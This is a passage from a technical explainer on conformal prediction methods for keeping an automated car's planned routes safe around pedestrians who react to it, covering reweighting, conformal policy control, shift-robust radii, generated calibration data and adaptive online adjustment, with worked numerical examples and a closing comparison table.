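- With weights, the trial runs add up to 32 × 0.5 + 8 × 3 = 40, and an upcoming close pass adds 3. The radius has to include 90% of 43, or 38.7, which happens only at the largest score, 1.10 metres. Coverage is then about 93%.

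The calculation doesn't use β_T. It assumes only that people react to the same actions in the same way under both policies, so it works even if a small change in the actions causes a large change in their reactions.

However, uneven weights make the data less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of runs is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 1,600/80 = 20 in this example, half the actual number of runs.

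Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They sampled the test cases unevenly to create a shift, and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases instead of the intended 90%, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

These guarantees are averages over all possible calibration sets. According to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the weighted method can also give a guarantee for the calibration set in hand if it runs at a stricter level. How much stricter depends on the analysis. In one of the paper's examples, the largest weight is 21, so any bound that scales with the largest weight divides the effective size of the calibration set by 21, and 1,000 runs count as about 48.

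### Reweighting when several agents interact

If the car uses feedback, its actions depend on what the others do. Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out the weights for this case. The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of factors, one for the ego agent's choices and one for how everyone moves in response. A change in the ego agent's policy leaves the factors for everyone's movements unchanged, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

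w = product over all steps of π_new(action | state) / π_old(action | state)

The engineers wrote both policies, so they can calculate this exactly without knowing how anyone reacts.

The weight of the upcoming run is harder to find, because it depends on a path that hasn't happened yet. Kuipers and colleagues use the largest weight among the paths the prediction region could contain. They search for it by simulating runs with a model learned from the old data. If the search misses the largest weight, the region may be too small.

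One test of the weighted method used a simulated race between three small cars, with a coverage target of 95% and only four time steps. In the calibration data, the ego car replaced its normal action with a random one 20% of the time. When this share rose to 70%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 93.0% of runs, while the weighted method covered 95.5% with a threshold about 10% larger. In another simulation, with 12-step predictions, the weighted method returned an infinite region for up to 6.6% of test cases, and its coverage still fell below 95% under the larger shifts.

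Long runs are difficult because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its actions. If every action in a 50-step run is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy, the run has a weight of about 9,100.

### Why the weights fail for a fixed list of actions

A deterministic open-loop plan produces its own action list with probability 1 and every other list with probability 0. If the engineers change even one command, each old run has a weight of 0/1 = 0, and the upcoming run has a weight of 1/0, which is infinite. All the weight then falls on the upcoming run's score, which is still unknown, so the radius is infinite.

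Adding noise to the commands makes the weights finite. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the engineers shift all T commands by Δ, the effective number of runs is roughly

n × exp(−T·Δ²/σ²)

With 1,000 runs of 50 steps and σ = 0.1 metres per second, a shift of 0.02 metres per second leaves about 135 effective runs. That shift is almost 30 times the change that the policy-distance bound allowed with the same noise, but it moves the car only 10 centimetres over the whole run. At 0.05 metres per second, the formula gives less than one effective run.

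The engineers also have to choose the new policy before they look at the scores, but a planner normally uses the measured radius to choose its route.

### Blending a trusted policy with a new one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, developed a method for choosing the policy from the same data that certify it. Estimating the risk of many candidates and picking the boldest one that looks safe would favour candidates whose estimates happen to be too low. Their method instead moves gradually from a trusted policy towards a new one:

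1. Run the trusted policy π_0 and record each action and whether it broke the safety constraint.
2. Train a new policy π_new by any method.
3. Choose a cap b and make a blended policy whose action probabilities are proportional to min(π_new, b·π_0). With a very small cap, this is the trusted policy. With a large one, it is the new policy.
4. Start with the smallest cap. Reweight the recorded runs to estimate the blended policy's risk, and add an allowance that treats the next run as a failure.
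5. Raise the cap until the estimate exceeds the permitted risk, then use the last cap that passed.

Suppose that the trusted policy drives fast in 10% of runs and the new policy in 80%. In 100 trial runs, two of the 90 slow runs and two of the ten fast runs were unsafe. If the true failure rates are 2% for slow runs and 20% for fast runs, the blended policies compare as follows:

| Cap | Share of fast runs | True risk | Estimated risk with allowance |
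|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 1.6 | 44% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| 8 | 80% | 16.4% | 22.6% |

The method limits the probability of an unsafe run directly, so it doesn't need a tube or a radius. With a limit of 10%, the search stops at a cap of about 0.8, while an engineer who knew the true rates could go up to 1.6. More trial runs would narrow this gap.

When each run either breaks the constraint or doesn't, the theorem of Prinster and colleagues limits the average risk to

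α + max(α, 1 − α)·ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one observation replaces another. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 11.8%. The average covers all possible calibration sets and all situations, so the risk in a particular situation may be higher. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute after several rounds of updates, so the experiments used approximations.

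Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tasks where nobody reacts to the agent. In one, a program chose which data points to learn from while avoiding forbidden ones. On all three datasets, the method kept violations at the chosen limit of 20% while the program's predictions improved. In another, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols for a problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon unusable. Limiting that share to somewhat above 60% led to slightly better sequences than setting no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The limits worked in these tests, but such high failure rates would be unacceptable around people.

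For a fixed list of actions, the weights fail here for the same reason as before. Engineers can still blend two fixed plans by drawing lots before each run. Take the earlier plan whose failure rate was at most 7.4%, with 95% confidence. If the engineers drive the new plan in 2.8% of runs, the overall failure rate stays below 10% even if the new plan fails every time:

0.972 × 7.4% + 2.8% ≈ 9.99%

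After 2,000 runs, the new plan would have driven about 56 times, more than the 29 runs that the exact binomial rule needs to give a radius. This method requires no knowledge of how people react, but its guarantee covers only the average person, not someone who meets the new plan in one of those 56 runs.

### Widening the radius for a stated amount of change

When the old runs contain nothing like the new plan, engineers can instead state how different the new scores might be. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe a change with two numbers. Every score may rise by up to ε, now a distance, and in addition a fraction ρ of runs may change in any way at all. The radius that covers every such change is

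r = (the score level that covers 1 − α + ρ of old runs) + ε

This holds because at least a fraction 1 − α + ρ of the old scores are no larger than the first term. Adding ε covers the small changes, and at most a fraction ρ of runs change by more than ε, so at least 1 − α of the new scores stay within the bound.

In the earlier list of 19 scores, the ordinary radius was 0.52 metres. With ε = 0.1 metres and ρ = 0.04, the engineers need the score for 94% coverage, which is the largest, 0.71 metres. Adding ε gives a new radius of 0.81 metres. If they kept 0.52 metres, coverage could fall to about 71%, four percentage points below the earlier figure for a 0.1-metre rise alone.

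The two numbers suit pedestrians who either wait or walk on, because ρ covers those whose decision changes and ε covers the rest. The update based on β_T is the special case with ρ = 0 and ε equal to β_T times the change in the plan. The method also works for fixed action lists, because the new paths don't have to overlap with the old ones.

But the radius can rise steeply with ρ. In the earlier example where 9% of pedestrians stray much further than the rest, a ρ of 0.02 makes the radius five times as large. If ρ reaches α, no finite radius is enough.

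Engineers can't determine ε or ρ from the old runs. If they can justify one pair of values that holds for every plan the car may drive, they avoid the circular dependence between plan and radius, but those values will usually be large.

### Generating data for a new environment

Data from a similar environment need a smaller correction. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, produce such data with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. They assume that people's behaviour varies with something the car can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. The network learns what forecast errors look like at different values of this quantity. During a drive, the method works as follows:

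1. The car measures the quantity over a short period.
2. The network generates 500 to 1,000 forecast errors for that value.
3. The planner calculates a conformal radius from them.
4. It widens the radius to allow for the difference between generated and real errors.

If this allowance is large enough and the planner always finds a route, the whole run is safe with the required probability.

The researchers simulated a car sharing a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. They created ten environments in which the other agents' destinations moved further and further sideways, and used five to train the network. The car identified its environment from the others' average sideways speed. The tests included an open-loop planner and one that kept replanning. The target was 90% coverage.

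- With a radius from a single fixed environment, the open-loop planner often violated the safety constraint.
- Using generated errors without the extra allowance, it still had some violations.
- With the allowance, both planners were almost always safe and kept coverage at the target in all ten environments. This was true whether the researchers estimated the allowance from test data, using an algorithm by Aolaritei and colleagues, or calculated it from a theoretical bound.

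Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage was poor. With up to 1,000 generated samples, each planning step took less than half a second.

These environments changed for reasons unrelated to the car's plan. Rahaman and colleagues leave changes caused by the car itself to future work. An engineer could use the planned passing distance as the observed quantity and train the network on plans that pass at 2, 2.5 and 3 metres. This might work for a plan at 2.25 metres. A plan at 1 metre would lie outside the data, as revised plans usually do. Four of the five unseen environments in the experiment lay between environments the network had learned from, so the results give little evidence about plans outside the data.

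### Replanning and adjusting the radius online

Engineers can also give up open-loop control. A car that measures the pedestrian's position during the run can respond when she leaves the forecast path, and it can use its recent forecast errors to adjust the radius.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for this adjustment. The planner keeps a working risk level a(t) and uses the radius that covers a fraction 1 − a(t) of recent errors. After each step, it updates the level:

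a(t+1) = a(t) + γ·(α − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers a(t) by 0.0045, which makes the radius larger. Each hit raises a(t) by 0.0005, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

If a(t) starts at 0.1, the share of misses over T steps differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ)/(γ·T)

This holds however people behave, even when they react to the car. While a(t) is below zero, the rule sets the radius to infinity, so no further miss can occur.

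Gibbs and Candès also tested the rule on forecasts of how strongly 12 share prices would fluctuate, again with a target of 90%. They measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. Coverage varied no more than it would by chance when they used the rule, but with a fixed risk level it sometimes fell far below the target, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

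You can infer little about a particular moment from a long-run average. With γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, so it guarantees an average within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 steps. That is half an hour at ten steps per second, so the bound is useless for a five-second run.

The misses can also be consecutive. Suppose the pedestrians are easy to predict for 90 seconds, which gives 900 hits. The level a(t) climbs from 0.1 to 0.55, and the radius shrinks until it covers fewer than half of the recent errors. The car now passes closer to the pedestrians, and they react more strongly. If the next 100 steps are all misses, a(t) returns to 0.1. The miss rate over the 100 seconds is exactly 10%, as intended, but the margin was invalid for ten consecutive seconds. This cycle could repeat forever without violating the theorem.

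A larger γ ends such a cluster sooner but makes the radius vary more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later version that adapts to the size of the shift and has coverage bounds over shorter periods. Its bound on coverage at a given moment requires coverage to change smoothly with the risk level.

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, built adaptive conformal prediction into a planner that looks several steps ahead and replans at every step. It was meant to handle cases such as a pedestrian who stops when a robot comes too close. The planner learns its margins as it operates, without earlier trial runs. However, the error of a six-step forecast becomes known only six steps later, so the margins for longer forecasts rely on older information. The theorem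 covers only forecasts one step ahead, and only on average over time, whereas a car that needs two seconds to brake has to rely on forecasts much further ahead.

An open-loop planner can use the same rule between runs by treating each complete run as one step. With γ = 0.05, at most 11.9% of 1,000 runs leave the tube, even if the plan changes after each run. But three misses in a row lower a(t) from 0.1 to −0.035, which makes the radius infinite for the next seven runs. The guarantee holds only if the car stays parked for those runs, so engineers need a safe fallback. Misses can still cluster, since ten in a row after 90 hits would fit the rule.

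### Comparing the methods

The table includes the update based on β_T for comparison.

| Method | What it guarantees | What engineers must know | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update based on β_T | With a stated confidence, each new plan is safe in at least 1 − α of runs | An upper limit on β_T | Reactions jump, or β_T is too large to be useful |
| Reweighting | Coverage of at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets | The action probabilities of both policies | Fixed action lists, long runs with extreme weights, or a policy chosen after seeing the scores |
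| Conformal policy control | Average risk of at most α plus a term that depends on stability | A trusted safe policy, and the action probabilities of both policies | The trusted policy never tried the new actions, or the situations change |
| Drawing lots between two fixed plans | An overall failure rate of at most α | An upper limit on the old plan's failure rate | People who meet the new plan need protection too |
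| Widening for a stated change | Coverage of at least 1 − α for every change within ε and ρ | Valid limits ε and ρ | The limits are too low, or ρ reaches α |
| Generated data with widening | Safety for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α | An observable quantity that predicts behaviour, data from similar environments, and a limit on the network's error | The new plan causes reactions outside the range of the data |
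| Online adjustment | A miss rate close to α over a long period | Nothing about reactions, but a safe fallback for when the radius is infinite | Runs are short, or a cluster of misses would be dangerous |
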